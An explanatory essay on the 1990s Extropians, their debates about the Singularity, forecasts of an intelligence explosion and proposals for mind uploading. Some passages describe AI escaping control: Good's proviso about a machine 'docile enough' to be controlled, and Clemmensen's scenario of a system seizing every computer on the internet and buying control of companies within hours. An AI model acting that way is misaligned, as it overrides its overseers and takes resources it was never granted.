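# The Extropians, the Singularity and the idea of surviving it by uploading first

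## Who were the Extropians, and where did they get the idea of the Singularity?

The Extropians were a loose group of programmers, scientists, philosophers and libertarians, most of them American, who gathered in the 1990s around a magazine called *Extropy* and its mailing list. They hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human life, including aging and death. This made them transhumanists, people who think humanity can and should use technology to improve its bodies and minds, to the point where the result may no longer count as human.

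They often discussed the Singularity, the expected point at which minds smarter than humans take over the making of progress. Such minds might be machines or people, since many Extropians thought that a computer could one day run a model of someone's brain. They called the transfer of a mind to such a computer uploading. This led to the proposal that if somebody is going to build or become the first superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human's), an individual's safest course might be to upload before anyone else gets there. Some on the list took this plan seriously. Others thought no individual could win such a race, or doubted that there would be one.

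### The magazine and the mailing list

Max More grew up in Bristol, studied at Oxford and moved to Los Angeles in 1987 to work on a doctorate in philosophy. He and Tom Bell, who wrote under the name Tom Morrow, published the first issue of *Extropy* in the fall of 1988. They printed fifty copies, according to *The Subculture*, a history of the movement's beginnings. According to Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ*, Bell had coined the word "extropy" that January.

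The magazine had published seventeen issues by 1996, and the index in Reboil's *Extropy* shows that its interests settled early. The second issue already had a column of nanotechnology news and a review of *Mind Children*, the book in which the roboticist Hans Moravec proposed moving human minds into computers. Max More wrote both under his original name, Max T. O'Connor. Moravec, the cryptographer Ralph Merkle and the programmer Hal Finney later contributed to the magazine.

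More and Bell also set up the Extropy Institute. *The Principles of Extropy*, by Cordeiro, who later served as one of the institute's directors, dates its founding to 1990. More recalled in the Roots of Progress newsletter that the founders were two graduate students with no money. The institute dated its e-mail list to 1991 and held its first conference on April 30 and May 1, 1994, at a hotel in Sunnyvale, California. In *Pre-Extro I conference party*, Whitaker (1994) invited Extropians to his house the night before, along with the cypherpunks, a related movement that wanted to protect privacy with cryptography.

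Most of the arguments about the Singularity took place on the mailing list. New subscribers in 1996 got a welcome message that the list's manager reposted that October (McFadzean (1996), in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*). It listed the group's interests as life extension, the augmentation of intelligence, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology, space colonization and "individualist, voluntary approaches" to politics. It also told subscribers not to debate the basics. Anyone who argued for socialized medicine, or for dying a natural death at sixty, could expect other members to refute and then ignore them. The list had a private legal code for settling quarrels, with a judge and an adjudicator for appeals. Because of the rule against debating basics, people who thought death acceptable or governments necessary mostly stayed away. The members who remained disagreed about means and timing, and their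 agreement on goals doesn't show what anyone else would have thought of those goals.

The mailing list was busy nonetheless. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counts about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 messages a day. Besides More and Finney, the regulars included the economist Robin Hanson, the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was seventeen in late 1996 and already had a web page about the Singularity. In September 1998, after thirteen invited critics had written comments on the Singularity, Hanson got Vernor Vinge, the novelist who had popularized the idea, to defend it on the list for two weeks (Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*).

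### "Best do it so"

Max More condensed the philosophy into five principles: Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. Their initials spell "Best do it so", a mnemonic that Krieger, Forste and colleagues explain in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*. Unlike the others, Spontaneous Order is a claim about society, that order can arise from free exchange without anyone planning it. The group's libertarian politics entered the philosophy through this principle.

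"Extropy" plays on entropy, the physicists' measure of disorder. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Nobody could calculate this. More later conceded in the institute's FAQ that extropy is only a metaphor and that older definitions may have misled people about that. By 1998 there were seven principles, which Bostrom listed for the mailing list (Bostrom (2000), in *Re: Rebuilding the Extropy FAQ*): Perpetual Progress, Self-Transformation, Practical Optimism, Intelligent Technology, Open Society, Self-Direction and Rational Thinking. Only Self-Transformation and Intelligent Technology had kept their earlier names. Bostrom also passed on the point that all Extropians were transhumanists, but many transhumanists were social democrats or greens, or stayed out of politics.

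The wish for liberty went beyond politics. The institute's *Lexicon of Terms* has a 1990 entry by Morrow for the view that people should seek to void every limit on their freedom, including the laws of nature. Morrow also proposed a community named Extropia, where members could live by their principles undisturbed, and reposted the abstract in *Wanted: Extropia Article* (1998). In a 1999 speech quoted in CGS's *Advocates for transhuman*, More talked about mortality the way libertarians talk about governments, declaring that "we will no longer tolerate the tyranny of aging and death".

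In an answer for the FAQ, David Krieger drew a harder lesson from evolution, that progress needs both variation and selection. He argued that conservatives dislike variation and liberals dislike selection, whereas Extropians accept both. That means accepting that some people and ideas fail. This is comfortable enough when competitors are roughly equal, but people and a superintelligence would not be.

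### Transhumans, posthumans and the frozen

The institute called someone a transhuman if they use technology to extend their capacities and prepare to extend them further, and so are in transition from being human. A transhuman might become a posthuman, a being free of biological aging, with intellectual powers beyond the human range and perhaps no biological body. The institute's writers said posthumans would have greater potential for good or bad than humans, much as humans have compared with other primates.

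Molecular nanotechnology was supposed to make this possible. The term refers to machines that K. Eric Drexler described in *Engines of Creation*, which would build things atom by atom. Krieger and colleagues expected these machines to repair cells from inside, make computers far smaller, and examine a brain closely enough for someone to model it.

They also expected nanotechnology to revive the dead. Best, in *Cryonics*, defines cryonics as preserving a legally dead person at low temperature for possible revival, if future science can cure what killed them and undo the damage of preservation. Many Extropians had signed up. Merkle popularized the argument for doing so as a table with four boxes, based on whether you sign up and whether cryonics works. You live only if you sign up and it works, so the argument concludes that you may as well sign up.

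The editor of the surviving FAQ text noticed how much this resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that one should bet on God because there is everything to gain and nothing to lose. Merkle's table leaves out what the bet costs and how likely it is to succeed, and the FAQ acknowledges that the chance is small. Still, anyone who found the table convincing was likely to see the Singularity the same way, as a question of how to improve their own poor odds.

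### From von Neumann to *Marooned in Realtime*

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. For instance, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero, and it has no value at zero. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply the word to the history of technology. In 1958, a year after von Neumann's death, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before.

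In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted the passage but thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, not the creation of superhuman minds. If so, the word "singularity" is older than the meaning the Extropians gave it. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good had described machines designing ever smarter machines, without using the word.

Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science in San Diego and wrote science fiction, gave the word "Singularity" this meaning. In his own list of publications, he calls a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" (Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*). The Extropians themselves were unclear about the term's origin. Finney told the list in 1996 that Vinge had invented it in the novel *Marooned in Realtime* (Finney (1996), in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*). Yudkowsky doubted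 this, having first met the idea in a postscript to one of Vinge's short stories (Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*). The *Omni* piece came before both the novel and the postscript, but the novel, from 1986, popularized the term, as More said in conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil (More and Kurzweil, in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*).

The plot depends on the bobble, a sealed field inside which no time passes. People enter bobbles and come out years or millions of years later. Those who entered during one period of the future come out to find that humanity has vanished, and they do not know why. The travelers who went in shortly before the disappearance own far more powerful machines than those who went in only decades earlier, so the survivors can tell from one another's equipment that technology was advancing faster and faster. They cannot find out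 what happened next. Something may have killed everyone, or everyone may have turned into something else.

A writer for the magazine Reactor read the book in 1987, thought the Singularity was a terrific science-fiction idea, and was astonished to find Vinge treating it as more than fiction in the afterword. Readers with cryonics contracts had a further reason to take the idea personally, because they too might wake after the Singularity and find that the people who could explain it had gone.

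### Two definitions in one FAQ

Volunteers from the list wrote an FAQ, and the surviving text gives two different definitions of the Singularity.

One definition of the Singularity is the moment when technological progress is fastest. Progress accelerates through a feedback loop in which a new technology such as agriculture feeds more people, more brains are at work, and the next discovery comes sooner. This acceleration cannot continue forever, because it must eventually run into physical limits such as the speed of light. Progress must therefore reach a peak rate before it slows down, and this peak is "singular" because it happens once. On a graph, it is the steepest part of an S-shaped curve. The definition does not require superhuman minds, and a person could in principle live through the moment and notice it only afterwards.

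The other answer is Vinge's, as the FAQ presents it. In his novel, progress became very rapid and then mankind disappeared, at least as far as those who missed the event could tell. According to the FAQ, Vinge implied that those who disappeared had "ascended to a more sophisticated level of existence". The Singularity is then the horizon past which nobody can say anything useful about the future. The FAQ adds that a horizon moves with the observer, so this Singularity should recede as the years go by and nobody would ever reach it.

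The surviving text is a selection whose editor, signing as "rpm", kept revising it and adding remarks until 2011, so its wording needs some care. The fastest-progress definition is certainly old, because Sandberg's *Transhuman Page*, a collection of links from around the end of the 1990s, attributes it to the Extropians FAQ in nearly the same words. The passage about ascending has no outside support of this kind and may be the editor's own. The institute dropped both. *Announcing Extropy Institute's Transhumanist FAQ version 0.7* (Newstrom, 2001) introduced a re-edited FAQ, and a later edition of that FAQ describes a point or short period when "self-guided evolutionary development accelerates enormously", so that nobody can reliably conceive what lies beyond. It also says that some transhumanists do not find the notion useful.

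Finney noted in 1996 that some members of the list also used the word to mean a literally infinite rate of progress. Vinge, however, told the Australian writer Damien Broderick that he did not "necessarily see any vertical asymptotes", only superhuman intelligences in the near future and a different kind of difficulty in predicting anything after them (Broderick, in *What is the singularity?*). In *Some questions on the Extropy Institute philosophy* (2002), Yudkowsky insisted that the Singularity is the point at which technology improves on human intelligence, and dismissed the acceleration version as a "mutant spinoff meme". Vinge's own account supports this definition. It is also the only one on which uploading first makes sense as a strategy, since a person can try to be ahead of the first superhuman mind, but hardly ahead of a limit on prediction or the steepest part of a curve.

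### "Will it affect me?"

In November 1996 Yudkowsky asked the list to help him write a form letter that would introduce the Singularity to the public. In his outline, he defined the Singularity and soon turned to whether it was a good thing because, he explained, the first thing to occur to everyone is "Will it affect me?" He then covered the prospect of doom, followed by uploading. He said openly that he included uploading to calm the reader's instinctive alarm and make the Singularity attractive, which might help to head off a federal ban on nanotechnology. At least one advocate of uploading therefore valued it partly as reassurance, though this does not make it a bad idea.

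The Extropian principle of Self-Transformation made becoming a superintelligence the natural goal of a good life. Extropians also rejected "limits imposed by outsiders", as Finney wrote in the list's welcome message, and someone else's superintelligence could impose any limit on them. Finney pointed out that in the Vinge novel that gave them the idea of the Singularity, the vanished people had largely merged into a group mind, whereas Extropians pictured augmented individuals. When the journalist Jim McClellan visited a gathering in Los Angeles, one guest was already thinking about the body he would want after uploading, for when he chose to deal with the physical world (McClellan (1995), in *Up, up and away*).

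Finney also considered how the Singularity would feel from the inside. If it consisted of human-like minds running ten times faster, progress would be ten times as fast by the clock, but those minds would also experience ten times as much time, so progress would seem no faster to them than before. It would look like an upheaval to the people who had stayed at the old speed.

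## Why did they expect an intelligence explosion, and how soon?

Finney imagined minds that ran faster but were otherwise ordinary. Many Extropians expected more, because they thought a mind smarter than any human would also be better at making minds. I. J. Good had made this argument in the 1960s. Vinge added a date, and Yudkowsky added a calculation that seemed to show progress becoming infinite within four years. Whether these arguments were right mattered to anyone who hoped to upload first, because they would have to do it before the first superintelligence arrived.

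### "The last invention"

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951, before Good, that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1959 and returned to it three years later (Good, 1962). He now thought the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected that anyone who managed that could probably build the equivalent of a baby at many times the expense, and the equivalent of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

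Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the best-known version, which most writers date to 1965. He began by declaring that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. His argument then runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
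3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Defining a machine does not show that anyone will build it. A machine that could design a better one might not do so, since it may lack the goal, the materials or its owner's permission. The gains also have to stay large enough. If intelligence rises from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75, with each gain half the size of the last, it keeps rising but never reaches 2. The argument also gives no timescale, since it would hold equally well if each new machine took an afternoon or a century to design.

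The philosopher David Chalmers later tried to make the argument more rigorous. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) calls a machine AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it exceeds that person by as much as that person exceeds a mouse. His three premises are that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Each holds only if nothing prevents it, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. The premises also assume that intelligence is a single quantity by which one can rank different minds, which some people deny.

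Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behavior. A working upload would therefore count as AI, so Extropians who believed in uploading had already accepted the premise that outsiders found hardest to believe.

Chalmers quoted Good's passage about the last invention people need to make but, as people often do, left out the proviso that the machine must be docile. The omission is odd, because a machine that isn't docile could prevent people from ever inventing anything else.

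Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. According to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he also thought it fairly probable that the machine would have to be "ultraparallel", doing many things at once, even though computers might come to send pulses a million times faster than the brain does. He was too early with the date but right about the parallelism, since today's AI runs on chips that do thousands of calculations simultaneously.

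### Vinge's thirty years

At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vinge made the forecast that the Extropians argued about for the rest of the decade. He predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four ways such intelligence might arise. Computers might "wake up" with superhuman intelligence, or a large network might do so together with its users. People might become so closely connected to computers that they themselves counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

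Vinge thought that having several routes made the event more certain. This support is weaker than it looks because, by his own account, the first three routes depend on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware would delay all three. But hardware had improved very steadily for decades, and he based his date largely on that trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already spent thirty years promising such things in thirty years' time. To avoid the same criticism, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

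He also described an August 1992 workshop where estimates of the hardware needed varied widely. The supercomputer company Thinking Machines had gathered people to discuss how to build a machine that thinks. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume, in which case the computers might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computers double in power every two years, a thousandfold gap takes about 20 years to close and a ten-billionfold gap takes about 66.

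Vinge's window is close to Moravec's range. But Vinge also expected the software to need many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. If hardware matched the brain only toward the end of Moravec's range, Vinge's window would leave no time for those false starts.

Vinge argued that progress would speed up once superhuman minds existed because computers could simulate possibilities faster than people can. Natural selection tests a design by producing the animal and letting it live or die, so the world "acts as its own simulator". People can run through the possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Vinge concluded that the next step would be as radical as the one from animals to humans. He added that it might surprise even the researchers responsible,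 who thought they were "just tweaking some parameters".

Hanson, an economist, took this up in September 1998 because he wanted to know what exactly was supposed to grow. He read Vinge as claiming that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. History seemed to him to contradict that. Progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and economic growth had hardly changed during the twentieth century even though computers became vastly faster.

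Finney defended Vinge in an exchange that appears in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He wrote that the relation between speed and progress didn't have to be simple, and that computers might so far have done too little of the world's thinking to matter. If their total power kept growing, it would overtake that of all human brains within a few decades, and then exceed it thousands, millions and billions of times over. The ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor, provided that computers also got problem-solving methods as good as people's. Hanson replied that even on these assumptions he got an economy that doubled perhaps every two years, and he wasn't sure that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario, though it would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Finney's argument depends mostly on his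 proviso about methods, because the growth of computing power can't be used to predict when anyone will find them.

### Infinity in four years

Yudkowsky thought he could get an explosion from speed alone. In November 1996 Hanson had objected on the list that becoming smarter might get harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement. In his answer, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, relied on Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every two years. Suppose that a doubling really takes two years of the designers' own working time, and that the designers are themselves computer programs with human ability. After two years their successors run twice as fast, and get through the next two years of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the next one three. In years, the total is

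2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4.

After ten doublings, the designers run about a thousand times as fast as at the start, and only a day and a half of the four years is left. The infinitely many remaining doublings all happen in that time. The designers would notice nothing unusual, since each doubling would still seem to them to take two years.

Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and says the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described it earlier, in a 1985 article on the time scale of artificial intelligence. He points out that it is logically independent of Good's explosion, since minds could get faster without getting smarter, or the reverse. Both could also happen together. If each generation were 10% more intelligent as well as twice as fast, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within the four years. This is physically impossible, as Chalmers says, but he sees little reason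 to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits.

Members of the list objected to the calculation at once. Hanson answered that computer power is not the same as smartness. Another member replied that it didn't have to be, because the argument starts from computers already as intelligent as people, and from there speed is enough. This is a fair defense, but it means that someone must first solve the whole problem of AI by other means. Leitl, a regular on the list, denied that computing power was doubling steadily. He argued that chips might be getting faster, but the rate at which they could fetch data from memory was hardly rising. He expected a jump when massively parallel machines became common, then a halt at the limits of chip manufacture until nanotechnology arrived.

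Yudkowsky also claimed, wrongly, that his argument held no matter how the difficulty of the task grew. If each doubling takes *k* times as much work as the one before, the calendar time per doubling changes by a factor of *k*/2 at each step, and the total time is finite only when *k* is less than 2. With *k* = 1.5, the doublings reach infinity in eight years. With *k* = 2, every doubling takes two years, as if the designers had never sped up.

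A fixed delay in each doubling would also keep growth from becoming infinite. Designers who think a million times faster may still have to wait for a factory to make the chip. If that takes six months, the doublings would eventually come about once every six months, which is still very fast growth.

The day after Hanson's reply, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced a web page called "Staring Into The Singularity", which is where most readers came across the calculation. The page proposed an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. According to Chalmers, it predicted a singularity by 2021. Yudkowsky later marked the page obsolete and stopped endorsing either the date or the argument from hardware trends.

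### How much computer is a brain?

The Extropians' FAQ calculated a date in a way that anyone could check. Krieger and colleagues explained that the computers of 1998 weren't very smart because the brain had about 50,000 times their raw power. The brain has some 10^11 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, and each synapse can pass on at most about 1,000 signals a second, which gives a total of 10^17 bits per second. A 300 MHz chip that handles 64 bits at a time processes about 1.9 × 10^10 bits per second. For the cost of hiring one engineer, an employer could buy about a hundred PCs, which together process about 2 × 10^12 bits per second, or one 50,000th of the brain's total.

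Closing a gap of that size takes about 16 doublings, or 32 years at two years each. The world's total brainpower, human and computer together, should therefore start rising rapidly in about 2030. The same answer gives 2035 as the most common guess for the near edge of the Singularity, without explaining the five-year difference.

The figure for the brain is rough, because it assumes that every synapse works at its peak rate and that one signal at a synapse is equivalent to one bit in a chip. But even a tenfold error moves the date by less than seven years. The doubling time matters more. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* gave it as eighteen months, and at that rate the FAQ's 16 doublings end in 2022. Bostrom made his own estimates of the brain and of hardware, and expected superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

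Pricing the computers by an engineer's cost gives the date when a machine with the power of a brain becomes as cheap as a person. But the first group to build a superintelligence could spend much more than that. With the budget for a thousand engineers, it could have bought the same power ten doublings earlier, in about 2010. The date is therefore a poor guide to when such a mind first becomes possible.

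A thinking program may also need more or less computing power than one brain. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that a seed AI, a program that can improve its own design, might need a hundred times the brain's power just to run a crude version if its programmers imitated the brain clumsily. A tenth might be enough if they worked more efficiently than evolution had. These estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, or about twenty years of doublings in computing power.

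Others thought that the hardware was already good enough. Clemmensen (1996), in *Paths to the Singularity*, expected the first superhuman intelligence to be a partnership between a computer system and one or more people. The people would set goals and recognize patterns while the computer stored, searched and calculated. They would probably need only a screen, a joystick and a microphone to work together. The partnership would have to be only modestly better than the best human at technical invention. It could then rewrite its software to make full use of every computer on the internet, which Clemmensen thought would take a few hours at most. After that it would buy control of suitable companies and order new machine tools. He estimated that this would take a human-level planner between a few days and three weeks, and that the partnership might do it in hours. If Clemmensen was right, the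 date could not be predicted from hardware trends, because only the software was missing and somebody might write it at any time.

Chalmers also thought that software was the bottleneck, but he expected a long wait because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and he put the odds of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat better than even.

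### Thirty-four invitations

By 1998 people had been forecasting the Singularity for years without agreeing on what it would be. Sandberg acknowledged on his *Transhuman Page* that the term had no clear definition. Hanson, who complained that discussions of it wandered and examined nothing closely, set up the 1998 debate with Vinge so that everyone would discuss one person's version. He writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, including Good, Moravec, Drexler, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. None of these five wrote a comment. The 13 people who did were mostly science-fiction writers and members of the Extropians' own circle, so the debate tested the idea mainly on readers who already took it seriously. The discussion on the mailing list, from September 6 to 20, was open to anyone.

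Bostrom asked which of three claims the word "Singularity" stood for: that technological progress becomes extremely fast (verticality), that superintelligence arrives, or that nobody can know beforehand what follows (unpredictability). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but it wasn't clear what he would say if only some of them came true. For example, superintelligent machines might appear and progress might become extremely fast, but people might have predicted the outcome quite well. Bostrom wondered whether that would be a Singularity that Vinge had been partly wrong about, or no Singularity at all. He called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people didn't talk past one another.

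Broderick reported in his comment that Sandberg had divided the Singularity differently, into the transcension, the inflexion point and the prediction horizon. In a transcension, people turn into something completely different and unknowable, by augmentation or uploading. The inflexion point is the moment of fastest progress and the prediction horizon is the limit of foresight, as defined in the FAQ. Sandberg considered the transcension the most dangerous of these ideas, because it is so overwhelming that people stop thinking when they reach it.

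Whether the Singularity was still to come could depend on what the term meant. Another commenter, Damien Sullivan, argued on the list that companies and markets already do things no single mind can grasp, such as building a Boeing 747, so the Singularity has already happened as far as superhuman accomplishments go. Bostrom excluded this case by defining a superintelligence as an intellect. The scientific community doesn't qualify because nobody can hold a conversation with it, even though it can do things no individual can.

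Vinge concluded that superhuman intelligence could plausibly be created if technical progress continued for "another few years", and that progress after that would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He treated very fast progress as a plausible side effect of superintelligence, not as part of the idea of the Singularity. Of Bostrom's three claims, he thus kept superintelligence in full and unpredictability in a milder form.

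Hanson found this disappointing. He thought that with unknowability toned down, the main issue was timing. Most thoughtful people, in his view, would grant that superhuman machines might appear within a billion years and become hard to imagine, but Vinge expected them within decades, with the transformation following in a few years. When Vinge told the list that his two points left the form of the future open, Hanson wrote "O.K. Uncle" and gave up on the focused debate. He now took Vinge to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans. He thought Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen, but wasn't willing to elaborate on or defend them.

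This was a little unfair, since Vinge did rank the possibilities as he saw them on September 15, 1998, though he called any bet "really foolish". He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff, a sudden passage to superintelligence, which he expected to come from a system spread over many small computers. The second most likely was no Singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of large software. The enhancement of human intelligence and a gentle merging of people and machines into one global organism tied for third. Five years after telling his NASA audience that the Singularity would happen if it could, Vinge thought failure more likely than any route except a hard takeoff.

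### The dates in December 2026

| Source | What it predicted | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not by 2000 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky | A singularity | By 2021 | Missed |
| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | Four years left |
| Krieger and colleagues | A jump in total brainpower | About 2030 | Open |
| Bostrom | Superhuman AI | By about 2033 | Open |
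| Chalmers | Surprise at any human-level AI | If before 2040 | Looks too cautious |

AI systems now outdo most people, and sometimes the best specialists, at a wide range of intellectual work. But they still fail at some things that most people find easy, so none yet meets Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which must far surpass everyone at all intellectual work. Even so, AI systems already do part of the programming and research that goes into their successors, which Good expected only after an ultraintelligent machine had been built. An explosion might build up gradually from there, with no single machine that anyone could call the last invention.

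Yudkowsky's missed date doesn't refute his calculation, because the four years start only when machines match human designers in every part of the work. His mistake was to infer that starting point from a hardware curve. The FAQ's hardware curve has held up better. A good gaming graphics card of the 2020s performs tens of trillions of 32-bit operations a second, or about 10^15 bits by the FAQ's way of counting. A hundred PCs with such cards reach the FAQ's figure for a brain some years early. But computing power alone doesn't give machines an engineer's abilities. Programmers had to find methods that could use it, as Chalmers predicted, though they found them much sooner than he expected.

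Vinge had also suggested how to tell whether a Singularity was likely. He explained a future without one by "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", his guess that the most a software system can achieve grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of the hardware would then add the same small amount, and large projects would collapse under their own complexity. Vinge would bet on this outcome if programmers went on specifying exactly what their systems should do. He would bet on the Singularity if the most powerful systems instead came from unpredictable methods resembling biology, and he thought that people might be describing such systems in animal terms within ten or fifteen years. Neural networks began to take over AI in about 2012, fourteen years later. Engineers train them on data instead of writing out their behavior line by line, and often cannot explain why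 a network gives a particular answer.

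## How was a mind to be uploaded, and would it be the same person?

Someone who uploaded a brain would not have to work out how to make a computer intelligent, as AI researchers did, because the copy would have the original's abilities whether or not anyone understood them. In his 1998 exchange with Finney and colleagues, Vinge called this a special virtue of uploading, since it got around most people's arguments that machine intelligence was impossible.

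In *Uploading*, Merkle (1993) gave readers of *Extropy* the basic case in a few lines. A brain is a material object, the laws of physics describe how material objects behave, and computers can model those laws, so a computer can model a brain. The argument leaves open how much detail the model needs, how anyone could get that detail out of a head, and whether the result would be the same person, the question people quarreled about most.

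### Surgery, nanocomputers and frozen brains

The best-known procedure comes from Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) retold it as an operation on a conscious patient. A robot surgeon opens the skull and lays a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments scan the first few millimeters of tissue, mapping its chemistry and detecting the pulses between neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a thorough general knowledge of how human brains work to write a program that models the uppermost layer. The program runs on a computer beside the table and receives the same inputs as the tissue. The surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match the tissue's almost perfectly.

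The patient then gets a button. While they hold it down, electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the tissue and send the program's output to the rest of the brain. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the tissue and goes on to the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty and the abandoned body dies. After a moment of quiet and dark, the patient opens their eyes in a new body, in a style and color of their choice.

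The button is a limited test. If the program sends the right signals to the rest of the brain, including the parts that control speech, the patient will report no difference, whether or not their experience has changed. A few minutes of matching signals also cannot show that the program will learn and forget as the tissue would have.

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec described a version in which the surgeon replaces about 100 neurons at a time. The Extropians put the number of neurons at 10^11, so this would take a billion replacements, or about 32 years at one per second. To finish sooner, the surgeon would have to work in many places at once. The robot in Strout's *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* does this with billions of fingers, each a few nanometers across.

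For people who disliked surgery, Moravec suggested slower methods. Surgeons had treated epilepsy by cutting the thick bundle of nerves that joins the two halves of the brain, with surprisingly little effect on the patient. A computer connected to the cut ends could pass messages between the halves and learn to imitate both, then take over as the brain failed with age. Or someone could wear a computer like a pair of glasses for most of their life, while it learned to predict everything they said and did. Moravec also borrowed an example from Vinge's story *True Names*, in which an old woman going senile writes a program to replace each ability as she loses it.

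In the Extropians' FAQ, Krieger and colleagues preferred to replace the brain's neurons, a few at a time, with tiny computers that each model a single neuron. The mind would change from flesh to machine in place, with no gap in consciousness and no duplicate. They used the word "uploading" only for this gradual process.

The word "uploading" came from computer networks, where uploading a file meant sending it to a machine with more capacity. Some people had said "downloading", and Moravec still wrote of a "downloaded human mind" in 1992, but that word suggested that the new machine would have less capacity than the brain. The FAQ said hardly anyone would agree to such a move, since the point was to expand and speed up one's mind afterward.

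Merkle used "uploading" more broadly, for a procedure that takes the brain apart. He knew of no other way to get a sufficiently detailed description of it, and admitted that "most people most of the time object to this". The courts would object too, so he proposed to wait until the patient was legally dead. He expected the information in the brain to survive for a while after that, as data on a disk does when a computer is turned off, although the patient would probably lose their short-term memory. If the technology didn't exist yet, cryonics could preserve the patient until it did. Merkle, who was 41, compared the human body to hardware that fails after 70 years on average.

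Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes how a brain might be scanned and uploaded. Technicians would freeze the brain and examine it layer by layer, recording where each neuron is and what it connects to. They would then load the results into a computer model that also simulates how neurons behave. Chalmers reports a widespread view that this may be the first form of uploading to become feasible.

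Whether a frozen person could be uploaded depends on how much of the person the freezing leaves intact. Krieger and colleagues argued from microscope images that freezing mostly opened large cracks between cells, whose edges still fitted together like jigsaw pieces. That is encouraging for the large-scale structure, but a memory may depend on features much smaller than a visible crack. Chalmers wrote that nobody knew whether cryonics preserved enough information to reconstruct a working mind.

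### How big a computer?

Merkle first estimated how much data it would take to describe a brain atom by atom, the most detail anyone could want. Knowing an atom's position to within 0.01 nanometers is enough to tell which molecule it belongs to. A brain is about 0.1 meters across, so this is a precision of one part in 10^10, which takes about 33 bits for each of the three coordinates. A few more bits give the type of atom, for a total of about 100 bits per atom. The brain has about 10^26 atoms, so the full description takes about 10^28 bits.

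Most of that detail is unnecessary. A protein consists of thousands of atoms, but about 150 bits are enough to record which protein it is, its position and its orientation, and these determine the position of every atom in it. Merkle thought the description could be reduced further, to only the cells and their connections. At 100 bits for each of 10^15 synapses, that comes to 10^17 bits.

His lowest figure came from Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research. Landauer analyzed experiments that tested people's memory of text, pictures, music and nonsense syllables. After correcting for lucky guesses, he found that people retained about two bits per second, whatever the material. Over a lifetime this adds up to a little more than 10^9 bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

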